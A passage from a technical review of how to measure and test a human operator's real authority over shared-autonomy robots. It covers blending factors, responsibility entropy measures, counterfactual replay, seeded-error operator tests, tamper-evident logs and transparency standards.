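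The closer tracking is poor evidence of how well the operators steered. The software knew the path exactly, so at α = 0.8, a hand position 5 cm off the path put the arm only 1 cm off. Operators could have steered much worse and still tracked the path more closely. Because the software was never wrong, the experiment also could not distinguish justified trust from overtrust.

*The ironies of human factors* (2025), a response to Bainbridge, criticises the habit of treating variability in human performance as a liability to eliminate or control, and calls it an indispensable asset. An operator may depart from the usual procedure because they have seen something the designers did not foresee. A robot that automates the fine steering can support this kind of judgement by freeing the operator's attention, as long as the operator has a good view and a way to act on what they see.

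### How well the remedies work

Explanations should let the operator check the software's reasoning. Bainbridge pointed out that this works only if the computer uses methods and a speed that a person can follow, even if other methods would be more efficient. A large neural network that issues several movements a second does not meet that condition. A display of what the software is about to do is easier for the operator to check, and *What Is My Robot Thinking?* supports using one because it found a benefit from feedback. That experiment concerned goals, however, and an operator who can see that the robot is reaching for the right object may still miss a bad grip.

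Confidence displays can mislead people about what the software has checked. In the experiment by Leeper and colleagues, suggested grasps turned green if the arm could reach them without a collision, but the gripper could still fail to hold the object. The researchers noticed that able operators often deferred to these "checked" grasps instead of using their own judgement. "I executed without fully verifying and the grasp failed," one admitted. Other operators trusted the suggestions too little and adjusted good grasps into bad ones. These effects were observed rather than measured, but they could explain why suggested grasps brought no overall gain. A display that listed what the software had not checked would at least show the operator what still needed checking.

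Requiring operators to confirm an action does not ensure that they check it. The operators who deferred to green grasps had to confirm each one. In another of the four groups, people had to approve every movement before it began. They grasped 3.1 objects on average, no better than the people who steered directly, and were more bored than any other group. Bainbridge made the same point about an older remedy, requiring operators to keep a log, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

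Checking also takes effort. Bainbridge cited a study in which computer help made performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer's as well. It therefore makes sense to save confirmation prompts for consequential decisions and to show the evidence the operator needs beside the confirm button.

Periodic manual control addresses the loss of skill. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impractical. The proposal was based on how skills fade rather than on an experiment, and it would do little about automation bias. Practice with a robot has to cover the tasks the software normally does, such as grasping, at the usual latency. Direct control caused more collisions in the study by Leeper and colleagues, so a test bench is a better place to practice than a live job.

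Training on failures has had mixed results. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues handled frequent errors well, but seeing a guide robot fail did not stop anyone from following it in the staged fire. The robot had failed during a different task, which may be why people still followed it. If so, it would be better to train people on failures in the situations where they will have to catch them. Bainbridge noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so operators also need general strategies for working out what has gone wrong. She warned against making a working system fail more often just to keep people alert, because they would stop trusting it. Planting errors to test operators could also make them lose trust in the system.

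Some failures happen too fast for any of these remedies to work. Where a process can fail within a few seconds and without warning, Bainbridge called for a reliable automatic response. She argued against building the process if no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

### Signs of trouble and their innocent explanations

Operators who accept almost everything the software proposes may have stopped checking, or the software may almost always be right. Suppose it makes 1,000 proposals and five are wrong. An attentive operator who catches four of the five accepts 99.6 per cent of the proposals, and one who never looks accepts 100 per cent. Those rates are hard to tell apart, so the assessor has to check whether the operator caught the five wrong proposals. Finding them requires other evidence, such as video of the job, because the operator's rejections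 reveal only the errors the operator caught.

Very fast confirmations can mean that the operator clicks without looking. A click less than a fifth of a second after the prompt appears is too early to be a response to it, but it can still be a considered decision if the operator watched the arm approach and decided beforehand. An assessor can compare confirmation times in clear and ambiguous scenes. Unlike someone clicking by habit, an operator who is checking will usually take longer when two similar vials stand side by side.

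A late takeover suggests that the operator had lost track of what the robot was doing, though they may have noticed the problem early and waited to see whether the software would recover. Taking over also requires effort. Three of the 13 participants in the study by Lin and colleagues disliked high autonomy because switching to a lower level to fix an error was tedious. Latency can also make a prompt reaction look late in the robot's log, so the assessor should measure the reaction time from when the problem appeared on the operator's screen. Asking what the operator saw, and when, helps to distinguish inattention from a deliberate wait. In either case, a delay that left too little time to prevent harm needs fixing.

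Bainbridge's account of lost skill predicts that an operator will steer clumsily after a takeover and overshoot repeatedly. A damaged joint or a worsening link can cause the same movements. To find the cause, the assessor can have the same operator do a similar task under manual control, with an undamaged robot and the usual latency. If the overshooting persists, the operator needs practice.

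## Measuring how much the operator changes the outcome

An alert, skilled operator can have little effect on what a robot does if the software would have done nearly the same thing anyway. An assessor can estimate the operator's effect by asking how much control the operator felt, analyzing the robot's motion, examining statistics from many decisions, or rerunning a past job with a different command. These methods sometimes give different results for the same robot. For example, an operator may feel firmly in control of an arm that would have moved the same way without them.

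### What operators feel

Sense of agency is the operator's feeling of causing and controlling the robot's actions. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire. Psychologists also measure it indirectly, through intentional binding, which is people's tendency to underestimate the delay between their action and an event it caused. A shorter estimate suggests a stronger feeling of having caused the event.

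Collier and colleagues used a questionnaire to measure how much control people felt they had. In one test, their 24 participants steered the arm to a small can in five pairs of runs. They could not set α and did not know its value. In the second run of each pair, α was 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and participants then rated four statements, such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm". Ratings on all four fell as α rose. The software always knew which can to aim for, so wrong guesses about the target can't explain the fall.

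The study also found a correlation of 0.52 between sense of agency and the length of the gripper's path, so people tended to feel more in control on longer, less efficient runs. α probably explains much of this, since a low α leaves the steering to the person and also makes the path longer. The calculation treats the 120 ratings as independent, although each person gave five. The trade-off between agency and efficiency is not strict, because some runs at high α had close to the shortest possible path and still got agency ratings above the neutral midpoint.

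After each pair, participants said which run had given them more assistance, or that the two were equal. More people were right than wrong when α differed by 0.2 or more, but most judged the runs equal when it differed by 0.1. This threshold is rough, because each person judged each difference only once and got three of the five pairs right on average. The result still suggests that a software update could raise α from 0.3 to 0.4 without operators noticing.

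In a separate set of trials, participants set α themselves with a dial. The average α was at or near 0.5 in 54 per cent of these trials, but the dial started at 0.5 and α never changed in two-thirds of all the trials in the set, so people may have found it a nuisance to turn a dial while steering. The average was around 1 in a fifth of the trials, so some people were willing to accept nearly full assistance even though it tends to weaken the feeling of control.

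Collier and colleagues cite four other studies in which more automation improved people's sense of agency. In one, Inoue, Takeda and Kimura (2017) found that people credited themselves with improvements that came from the machine's assistance, even when they knew it was helping them.

Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four household robots that differed in who programmed or operated them. On a five-point scale, the sense of agency fell by about 2.0 points when a manufacturer or hired operator was in charge of the robot's behaviour, but by only about 0.9 points when the robot acted by itself after the user had taught it what to do. Participants watched a video rather than operating a robot, so the ratings reflect what people expect to feel. The results still fit the idea that a person can make a decision in advance and leave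 the robot to carry it out.

The comparator model, a leading theory of agency, could explain why the findings differ. It holds that people feel in control when what happens matches what they expected. Assistance that pulls the arm away from the joystick's direction creates a mismatch, while assistance that turns a shaky movement into the intended one removes one. The match can be close or poor whether or not the person caused the result.

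Self-report is therefore useful for finding out whether operators will accept a robot and whether they noticed it overriding them. A sudden drop in ratings is a good reason to check the logs. But a high rating is weak evidence of authority, because operators can't tell what the robot would have done if they had steered differently. In the tote experiment by Genua and colleagues, the software's average share was three times as high under one method as under another, yet people rated their control almost equally under the two.

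### The angle between command and motion

Collier and colleagues also proposed a measure that a computer can calculate while the robot is moving. The disagreement angle is the angle between the direction the operator commanded and the direction the robot executed:

θ = atan2(|a × a_user|, a · a_user)

Here a_user is the operator's command and a is the executed command, as in the blending rule. The cross product, a × a_user, grows as the two directions approach a right angle. The dot product, a · a_user, is positive when the directions are less than 90° apart and negative when they are more than 90° apart. The function atan2 converts these two numbers into an angle, from 0° for the same direction to 180° for opposite directions.

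In the earlier example, the operator commanded (1, 0) and the robot executed (0.2, 0.8). The cross product of these vectors has magnitude 0.8 and their dot product is 0.2, so the angle between them is about 76°. In the can experiment, runs with large average angles tended to get low ratings for sense of agency. Collier and colleagues suggest that the angle could be used as a proxy for the immediate feeling of control, but not for a person's considered judgement of who caused what.

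The angle between the commanded and actual directions can be small even when the operator has little authority. If α is 1, the operator has no control over the direction, but the angle is still zero when the operator happens to steer towards the object the software has chosen. The angle also shrinks when an operator stops resisting the software and steers along with it. Because the angle doesn't measure speed, it is zero even when the arm moves in the commanded direction at a tenth of the commanded speed.

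A large angle does not prove that the operator has lost authority, either. With α at 0.4, the operator could keep the robot going straight ahead by steering partly against the sideways drift. The joystick would then point about 42° away from the robot's path, but the robot would go where the operator wanted, if rather slowly.

The angle is more useful if the assessor first picks out the moments when the operator and the software commanded different directions. In the first example, their commands were 90° apart, and the motion was 76° from the operator's command but only 14° from the software's. If α had been 0.2, the motion would have been 14° from the operator's command and 76° from the software's. This comparison works only for steering. Many consequential decisions, such as whether to start a grasp, are choices between options and have no direction.

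### How much of the outcome the software predicts

*The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2018) proposes a measure of the operator's causal responsibility for choices of this kind. Causal responsibility is the part of the outcome that depends on the operator and cannot be predicted from the software's output. It is separate from the legal question of who should pay for damage.

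The measure uses entropy, which is the average uncertainty about an outcome, in bits:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Z is what the system finally does, such as "go" or "stop", and p(z) is the probability of each action. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, because nobody can predict it better than chance. A coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. One that lands heads 98 per cent of the time has an entropy of about 0.14 bits, since guessing "heads" is rarely wrong.

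Now suppose an observer can see everything the software produced, such as its sensor readings, its estimates and its proposal. Call all of this Y. Some uncertainty about the outcome usually remains, and its average is the conditional entropy, H(Z | Y). The total uncertainty H(Z) is the sum of what the software's output explains and what remains. Douer and Meyer assume that nothing random happens inside the system, so whatever remains must come from the human. Dividing it by the total gives the human's share:

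R = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

R is 0 if the software's output always determines the outcome, and 1 if the outcome has no statistical connection with that output.

Suppose software proposes "go" half the time and "stop" the other half. The operator vetoes 2 per cent of the "go" proposals and never turns a "stop" into a "go". When the software proposes "stop", the outcome is certain. When it proposes "go", the outcome is "go" 98 per cent of the time, which leaves 0.14 bits of uncertainty. The average over both cases is 0.07 bits. The outcome is "go" in 49 per cent of all cases, which gives a total entropy of almost exactly 1 bit, so R is about 0.07.

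If the operator vetoes 20 per cent of the "go" proposals, the uncertainty after a "go" proposal is 0.72 bits and the average over all proposals is 0.36 bits. The system now goes in 40 per cent of cases, so the total entropy is 0.97 bits and R is about 0.37. The number of vetoes has increased tenfold but R only about fivefold, so an assessor should not read R as the percentage of decisions the operator made.

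It is best to calculate R separately for each consequential decision, but R is undefined when the outcome never varies. In the vial example, the gripper always closes at the same force, so H(Z) is 0 and the formula divides zero by zero. The operator has no control over that force, but the statistics can't show this, so analysts have to list the decisions before calculating R.

### Laboratory tests of the measure

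Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested how well the formula predicts what people do. Sixty students acted as factory inspectors. Each student saw rectangles of varying height and had to reject the "defective" ones, which tended to be taller, while a red or green light showed an automated aid's classification. The heights of good and defective items overlapped, so neither the student nor the aid could be right every time.

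The researchers made the task harder for half of the students by changing the overlap. Students who worked alone and chose their cut-off well could be right about 69 per cent of the time on the hard version and 87 per cent on the easy one. Each student worked with both a weak aid, which was right 69 per cent of the time, and a strong aid, which was right 87 per cent of the time. The predicted values of R assume a perfectly rational person who knows how accurate the aid is.

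Another 30 students did the hard version with two strong aids. One was the same as before, and the other was tuned to catch almost every defect, so it also showed a red light for 65 per cent of the good items. The table includes only the overcautious aid from this second experiment.

| Student's task | Aid | Predicted R | Measured R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| Hard | Strong | 0.12 | 0.46 |
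| Easy | Weak | 0.87 | 0.85 |
| Easy | Strong | 0.47 | 0.60 |
| Hard | Strong but overcautious | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The measure gave broadly the expected results. Students contributed less when the aid was better and more when their own judgement was better. They also contributed much more when the aid's designers had weighed the two kinds of error differently from how the students had reason to. A robot operator who thinks a collision alarm is too cautious might also contribute more.

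Across the six combinations of task and aid, the average measured value correlated at 0.98 with the predicted one, but this overstates how accurate the predictions were. For students with the hard task and the strong aid, the formula predicted 0.12, and they scored 0.46 in the first experiment and 0.43 in the second. They overestimated their own ability and overruled the aid too often. In the first experiment they distinguished good items from bad ones less well than the aid did alone, so their high R reflected a contribution that made the results worse.

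On average, the students' ratings of their own contribution correlated strongly with the measured values (0.94 across the same six combinations). However, their ratings depended more on how good they thought the aid was than on how much they had contributed. An operator who wrongly believes that the software is poor might therefore report making more of the decisions than they do.

Onlookers found it harder to judge how much the person contributed. *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation* (Douer and Meyer, 2020) describes an experiment in which 30 students did the hard version while 30 others watched from behind. With the strong aid, the students doing the task had an average R of 0.49, which confirms that people tend to interfere too much with a good aid. They rated their own contribution at 4.5 out of 7 with the weak aid and 2.5 with the strong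 one, while the observers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1. The observers saw every light and click but still underestimated how much the aid had changed the person's role, so a supervisor's impression of who is deciding is a poor substitute for the log.

### A dairy operator with a score of zero

In *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (2019), Douer, Redlich and Meyer applied the formula to a cheese factory in Israel. A sensor signals when one of 30 milk containers is empty, and the control-room operator presses a button to flush the container with detergent. About once a month a sensor fails and reports that a full container is empty. If the operator then presses the button, the detergent ruins the milk.

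Before pressing the button, the operator can walk to the container, climb a ladder and look inside, which takes about 15 minutes. A needless check costs the factory about 750 shekels in lost production, and flushing a full container costs about 5,040. The alerts are right 99.975 per cent of the time. Operators estimated that they could tell from memory, with 90 per cent accuracy, whether a container was empty. Even when an operator believes the container is full, there is only about a 0.2 per cent chance that it is. Following the alert then has an expected cost of about 11 shekels, compared with about 748 for checking. A rational operator always presses the button, so R is 0.

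This zero is calculated from average figures, and nobody observed whether operators always comply. At the same costs, checking is worthwhile once the chance that the container is full exceeds about 13 per cent. A full container lasts about four hours, so someone who filled it half an hour ago has much better reason to doubt the alert than the average suggests. In one scenario the researchers put to staff, the shift supervisor knew the container had recently been filled but was out of the room when the alert arrived.

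The operator had real authority here because they had time to check and could refuse to press the button. R is zero because a rational operator would not refuse. In a delegated decision, the operator has no power to refuse. An assessor who confuses the two cases may conclude that the operator had lost authority over the decision when they merely had good reason to agree with it.

### What the score leaves out

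R depends on how unpredictable the operator's choices are, not on how good they are. Suppose the software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 500 are "go", and 100 of those 500 are wrong.

| What happens to the "go" proposals | R | Wrong ones carried out | Good ones blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| The operator accepts them all | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| The operator vetoes a fifth at random | 0.37 | 80 | 80 |
| The operator vetoes exactly the wrong ones | 0.37 | 0 | 0 |
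| Nobody is watching, and the link loses 2 per cent | 0.07 | 98 | 8 |

An operator who chooses at random has the same R as one who makes no mistakes. The formula also assumes that nothing random happens inside the system, and the last row violates that assumption. Lost packets, a slipping gripper or the random numbers inside a learned model make the outcome less predictable, and the formula attributes all of that unpredictability to the operator. An assessor can avoid part of this problem by recording what the operator chose as well as what the robot did.

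Leaving something out of Y also raises R. Suppose the screen shows an amber light beside 2 per cent of the "go" proposals, and the operator vetoes exactly those. If the log records only the proposals, R is 0.07. If it also records the light, R is 0, because the software's output now predicts every veto. The log therefore has to contain everything the software showed the operator, including warnings and confidence displays.

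R does not directly measure control, because it can miss an operator's influence entirely when the operator's behaviour is predictable. To take an unrealistic example, an operator who did the opposite of every proposal would change every outcome and still have an R of 0, since anyone who saw the proposal could predict the outcome.

The most serious problem for safety is that a rare veto hardly affects R, even if the veto is important. If the operator vetoes one "go" proposal in 10,000, R is about 0.0007. The formula has no term for consequences, so a veto that stops an arm from striking someone counts the same as one that prevents damage to a cardboard box.

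*Quantifying Responsibility with Probabilistic Causation* (2021), written about climate action, offers a measure that suits such cases better. It defines influence as the range of probabilities that an agent's options can produce for an outcome:

influence = highest probability of the outcome − lowest probability of the outcome

If the arm will certainly hit the person when the operator does nothing and certainly miss when the operator presses stop, the operator's influence at that moment is 1, even if such a moment comes once in ten years. If the stop command arrives in time in only 70 per cent of cases, the influence is 0.7. As in the test for delegation, only actions the operator can take in practice should count. Otherwise, a stop button would get a high value even if the operator couldn't see the person.

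R is still useful because a value close to zero means that the software's output almost always predicts the result of a decision, and the assessor can then find out why. The operator may be unable to change the decision, may have stopped checking, or may have checked every time and agreed.

### When people or conditions change

The formula also assumes stationarity, meaning that the probabilities stay the same throughout the measurement period. This is often untrue because people learn and get tired. Suppose an operator vetoes 20 per cent of "go" proposals in the morning and none in the afternoon, with equal numbers of proposals in each half of the day. R is 0.37 in the morning and 0 in the afternoon. The figure for the whole day is 0.24, which describes neither half and does not show that the operator stopped intervening in the afternoon.

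Douer and Meyer suggest calculating the measure at different times to see whether it settles. That requires a lot of data. If an operator vetoes 2 per cent of "go" proposals on average, there is a 13 per cent chance that a sample of 100 will contain no vetoes, and the estimate of R would then be 0.

Saad and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Levels of Influence and Causal Responsibility in Dynamic Decision Making Events*, built a model of decisions made as conditions change. The model uses the strength of a cause's effect, and they applied it to a choice between two categories. In the model, software has a major influence on people only with certain combinations of human and machine ability. The software must be very accurate, and even then it rarely sways a person who is also very good at the task.

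The operator's contribution can be sensitive to changes in their own ability, such as those caused by fatigue. Saad and Meyer call this a "Responsibility Cliff". An inspector who can spot a cracked pipe at the start of a shift may overrule the software when it misses one. Late at night, the same inspector may see the crack less clearly and accept the software's result, even though neither the software nor the rules have changed. A measurement taken with rested operators could therefore overstate how much they decide at the end of a long job.

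What people are told about their role can change their contribution too. In *Context-Based Human Influence and Causal Responsibility for Assisted Decision-Making* (2025), Saad and Meyer had 400 people detect signals with automated help. People who supervised the automation's decisions tended to contribute less than people who received its advice and decided for themselves. Douer and Meyer's original formula gives the same value whether an action needs the operator's approval or goes ahead unless the operator stops it, as long as the operator is rational and makes the same choices. Real people may not make the same choices, so a score measured on a robot that needs approval can't be assumed to apply to one that acts unless the operator stops it.

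### Replaying a case with a different command

A statistical score describes many decisions at once, and Douer and Meyer note that it does not assess responsibility for a single past event. Counterfactual replay addresses single events by taking a logged case, changing what the operator did, and running the case again to see whether the outcome changes. In the dairy, the operator's R is zero, but the outcome in this case depended entirely on the operator, because the milk would have survived if the operator had looked inside the full container before pressing the button.

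To replay a robot's decision, the assessor restores the scene, the robot's position and the software version to what they were shortly before the decision, then runs the case with the operator's original input. If the robot does not do roughly what it did the first time, the replay is missing something and can't support any conclusion. Once the replay reproduces the original result, the assessor can remove the operator's input, reverse it, strengthen it or move it half a second earlier, changing one thing at a time.

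In the blending example with α fixed at 0.8, the robot would move sideways in the same direction in every replay, whatever joystick command the assessor tried. The log of the original run might contain no sign of this, because an operator who agreed with the software would have had no reason to push the other way.

In the two-bottle failure that Fontaine and Nikolaidis found, the result would depend on whether the assessor tried gentle steering or a full push. Replaying only the strongest command would show that the operator could choose the bottle, but not how much effort that took. It is therefore best to decide beforehand which commands a competent operator might reasonably give, and to try all of them.

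Suppose the operator presses stop just as an automatic safety filter also stops the arm. Removing either one alone changes nothing, because the other would still have stopped the arm, but that doesn't mean neither mattered. Douer and Meyer describe an earlier model that deals with this by giving each participant a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed before that participant's action makes a difference. Here the assessor has to switch off the filter before the operator's command makes a difference, so N is 1 and the operator's responsibility is 1/2. Without a filter, N would be 0 and the operator's responsibility would be 1.

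Douer and Meyer consider this model of limited use for designing systems because it is retrospective, covers only one known set of actions, and leaves out chance. An assessor examining one known case needs a retrospective model, and can account for chance by repeating the replay under slightly different conditions, such as a little more latency or a shifted starting position, and counting how often the outcome changes.

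Replay becomes less reliable the longer it runs. Once the arm leaves its recorded path, the recorded video no longer shows what its camera would have seen, so a simulator has to generate new pictures. The log also can't show how the operator would have reacted to the new situation. The assessor can put a real operator in the simulator from that point, or use a model of how operators behave. *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* uses a model of behaviour to simulate semi-autonomous driving cases in which each action depends on earlier ones.

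Short decisions need much less guesswork. To judge whether a gripper would have stopped if the operator had pressed the button 300 milliseconds earlier, an assessor can measure the delays and stopping times involved. It is harder to judge whether a rescue robot would have found someone if it had turned left ten minutes earlier, because the simulator may represent the building badly. For a long job, the assessor can replay only the last few seconds before each consequential decision.

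The choice of cases to replay matters as much as the choice of commands. Replaying only accidents would distort the results because the operator did not prevent the harm in any of them, and replaying only smooth runs would rarely test a disagreement. A fairer sample includes every logged case in which the operator and the software disagreed about a consequential decision, plus some random cases, because an operator who has stopped checking leaves no disagreements in the log. If a reasonable correction would have changed the result in nearly all the sampled cases, the operator could still intervene, and the problem is more likely to be attention. If it would have changed the result in almost none, more training or a better warning won't help until someone changes the software.

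## Testing, recording and legally requiring operator authority

Replay covers only situations that have already happened. An assessor has to create the situation in a test to find out whether an operator could stop the robot over a bad link, or would catch a mistake that the software makes once a month. A buyer can also demand a test before the robot goes into service, when there are no cases to replay.

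### Four tests

The tests need a mock-up of the real job, a harmless load and the people who will operate the robot. They should cover every consequential decision that supposedly belongs to the operator.

The assessor tests stopping first, because somebody may have to stop the robot quickly during the later tests. This test uses the longest delay at which the robot will still work. If the robot will not move when the delay exceeds 600 ms, the assessor sets the delay just under 600 ms. A robot that only checks for gaps between packets will keep moving under a steady delay, however long, so the assessor has to use the longest delay recorded on that link.

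To test whether the operator can stop the arm, the assessor puts a dummy hand in its path or makes the load start to slip at a moment the operator cannot predict. The arm must stop before the damage would have become permanent. The assessor then makes the software aim at the wrong object and asks the operator to take the arm to another one, to check that the operator can redirect the arm as well as stop it.

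In the second test, the assessor switches off the assistance partway through a task, for example while the gripper is holding a vial. The operator may work more slowly than before. They pass if they bring the robot and its load to a safe state, and also finish the task when stopping halfway would be dangerous. People who control a robotic arm through a brain interface may be unable to finish any task unaided, so their robot needs a safe state that they can reach without the assistance.

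The third test inserts wrong suggestions into realistic work. The software highlights the wrong vial, proposes a weak grip or fails to outline an obstacle, and the operator must correct the error in time. The assessor must also limit how many correct suggestions the operator may reject, perhaps to 5 per cent, because an operator could otherwise catch every error by rejecting everything.

In the last test, the assessor repeatedly breaks the link while the arm is moving freely, gripping, carrying a load or counting down to an action. Some breaks should stop only the commands and others only the video. The robot has to start its preset behaviour within the time limit without dropping anything. When the link returns, the robot has to wait until the operator deliberately takes control again.

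| Test | Trials, all passed | Failure rate still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Stop triggered automatically at worst-case latency | 299 | 1% |
| Stop or redirection by an operator at worst-case latency | 59 | 5% |
| Assistance removed | 29 | 10% |
| Seeded wrong suggestions | 60 | 5% |
| Loss of link | 300 | 1% |

These numbers might be enough for a robot whose worst mistake breaks equipment, but they are far too small for one that could kill somebody. Even 2,995 perfect stops would not rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand, so the stop circuit also needs ordinary safety engineering, such as duplicate parts.

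### How many trials are enough

The last column of the table comes from one formula. If n independent trials produce no failures, the highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95 per cent confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If operators catch all 60 seeded errors, the one-sided 95 per cent upper confidence limit on their miss rate, p, is 4.9 per cent. Operators who miss one error in 20 on average would still have nearly a 5 per cent chance of catching all 60.

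A test that allows no misses also often fails good operators. A group that misses only 1 per cent of errors would fail it 45 per cent of the time. An assessor can allow one miss in 93 errors, or two in 124, and still rule out a miss rate above 5 per cent. The same group would fail the 124-error test only 13 per cent of the time. The assessor has to choose the number of trials beforehand, because a team that can start again after every miss will eventually pass.

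If one person catches sixty errors, the result is mostly evidence about that person. Suppose one operator in ten never checks anything. A test that instead gives 12 operators five errors each has a 72 per cent chance of including at least one such person, and raising the chance to 95 per cent takes 29 operators. The studies that Hagenow and colleagues reviewed had a median of ten participants, well short of 29. If ten operators each try something once and all succeed, the true failure rate could still be 26 per cent.

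Tests with realistic error rates take a long time. If one suggestion in 100 is wrong, a test that includes 60 errors needs 6,000 suggestions, which take 50 hours at one every 30 seconds. Making one in six wrong would cut this to three hours, but participants in Lin and colleagues' experiment did well at close to that error rate. The shorter test would show how people cope with unreliable software, but the worry is how they cope with software that is nearly always right.

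### Operators who expect a test

Operators will probably look harder than usual if they know someone is counting their misses. An announced test therefore shows only what they can do when they are trying, which makes failing it strong evidence of a problem.

Airport security partly solves this problem with software that occasionally inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, then displays a message afterwards explaining that it was a test. Screeners know that this happens but not when. Robot operators could agree to a similar arrangement, with 60 test errors spread over several months of work.

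Seeding errors would be safe only where the robot can halt before an error does harm, but it must not halt so early that it reveals the error. The screen should identify each seeded error immediately afterwards, so that operators don't blame the software for it. This might reduce the loss of trust that Bainbridge feared from deliberate failures, though operators could start to treat real errors as tests.

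An assessor can check the logs to see whether operators behave differently when they are being tested. If they normally confirm a suggestion in 0.8 seconds but take two seconds during the test, the test result is probably better than their normal performance. The results apply only to the software version tested, because an update may change which errors the software makes or how strongly it resists correction.

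### What a record has to contain

After an accident, a log entry reading "operator confirmed grasp" does not establish who decided on the grasp. The operator may have confirmed a different object from the one the robot picked up, or confirmed the grasp before the picture of the object arrived.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| Raw operator input, before mapping or smoothing | What the operator commanded |
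| Software's command, before arbitration | What the software would have done alone |
| α on each axis, and changes of mode | How the two commands were weighted |
| Inferred goal and the confidence in it | Whether the software had misread the operator |
| Everything on the operator's screen | What the operator could have known |
| Final command, measured motion and any action by a safety filter | What the robot did |
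| Synchronised times for all of these | Who acted first |
| Software version and settings | Which rules applied, and which copy to use in a replay |

The clocks need particular care. Suppose the operator presses stop 150 ms before the gripper closes, but the console clock runs 200 ms ahead of the robot's. The press will then be logged 50 ms after the gripper closes. Recording when each picture appeared on the screen matters for the same reason.

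Most of this data takes up little space. Fifty signals recorded 100 times a second at four bytes each fill about 72 megabytes an hour. Video at 5 megabits per second takes 2.25 gigabytes an hour, so engineers may be tempted to leave it out. But the record needs the video as the operator saw it, because that version may have been compressed, blurred or frozen when the robot's original was not.

### The ethical black box

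Winfield and Jirotka proposed in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017) that every robot carry an equivalent of the aircraft flight recorder. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) supports the idea but leaves open which data the recorder should keep, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) answers some of these questions in a draft standard for robots that interact with people. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so the recorder cannot affect what the robot does. Each record includes the date, the time to the millisecond, and the robot's own clock time in case the two clocks differ. When the memory is full, new records overwrite the oldest. A recorder that has room for 100,000 records and writes ten a second holds less than three hours of data, so an investigator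 has to retrieve the data before anyone puts the robot back to work.

The draft has fields for motor commands and actual positions, sensor readings, camera images, and the robot's decisions with the reasons for them. All of these are optional, so a recorder could comply without storing any decisions. The draft also has a field for typed commands but none for joystick input, presumably because social robots rarely have a joystick. Even the earliest flight recorders logged how pilots moved their controls. Makers of teleoperated robots could record the operator's input and α in a field that the draft leaves for manufacturers to define, but their formats might then be incompatible.

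### Signed logs

The checksum at the end of each record in the draft reveals accidental damage. It does not protect against deliberate changes, because anyone who edits a record can calculate a new checksum. Resisting later alteration requires a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of the data. Changing the data changes the fingerprint, and with a sound hash function it is impractical to find other data with the same fingerprint.

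The recorder can chain the fingerprints together:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, recordₙ)

Here H is the hash function and hₙ is the fingerprint stored with record n. Since each fingerprint depends on the one before, changing record 500 changes its fingerprint and every later one. The recorder signs the newest fingerprint with a secret key, ideally held in a chip that never releases it. An investigator can check the signature with the matching public key but cannot use that key to make a new signature.

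Somebody who controls the secret key could still rewrite the whole chain and sign it again. The recorder can guard against this by sending its newest fingerprint every few minutes to an outside party, such as the customer or an insurer. Any later version of the log then has to match the fingerprints that party holds. Only records made since the last fingerprint was sent could still be rewritten unnoticed, which is a reason to send another immediately after an emergency stop.

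A signature proves that nobody has changed the log since the recorder signed it. The log may still be wrong, for example because a faulty program recorded the intended α instead of the one the robot used. Comparing the recorded commands with the measured motion can reveal some of these errors.

Even an accurate log cannot show what the operator understood. It can record that a warning was on the screen for four seconds, and an eye tracker might show that the operator looked at it, but the operator may have taken it for a routine message. The log also cannot show why an operator did nothing. An early interview can help, although memories fade and people may have reason to protect themselves.

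### The transparency standard

IEEE 7001, a standard from the engineering body IEEE, covers what people can find out about an autonomous system. It can apply to shared autonomy because its definition of an autonomous system allows for varying degrees of human intervention. The draft version, described in *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021), rates transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For each level, an assessor checks whether the system demonstrably has a particular property.

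The working group set level 1 to match what a well-designed robot of the time would already offer. Some higher levels required techniques still being researched. A robot might answer a user's question "why did you do that?" in plain language, and a more transparent one might also answer "what would you do if I fell down?" Winfield, Booth and colleagues consider a flight recorder's function essential for investigators.

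The standard, published as IEEE 7001-2021, has begun to influence research. *Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes an experiment whose designers used the standard to decide what information a service robot should give people.

A robot can score highly on transparency and still give its operator very little authority. For example, it could explain perfectly that it ignored the joystick because α was 1. The explanation would help the operator decide whether to use the robot again, but not to change what it was doing at the time. Transparency supports only the part of operator authority that concerns information, so an assessor has to test the rest separately.

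### Meaningful human control

"Meaningful human control" is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven set two conditions for it. Under the tracking condition, the system has to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts in its environment. Under the tracing condition, an outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understood what the system could do and recognised their own moral responsibility for it.

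In the two-bottle failure, the arm responded to the wrong estimate instead of the operator's reason for wanting the farther bottle. If that reason mattered morally, for example because the nearer bottle held the wrong medicine, the robot would fail the tracking condition. An operator who steers a robot by hand without having learned what its safety filter does might not meet the tracing condition, but a designer or manager could meet it instead.

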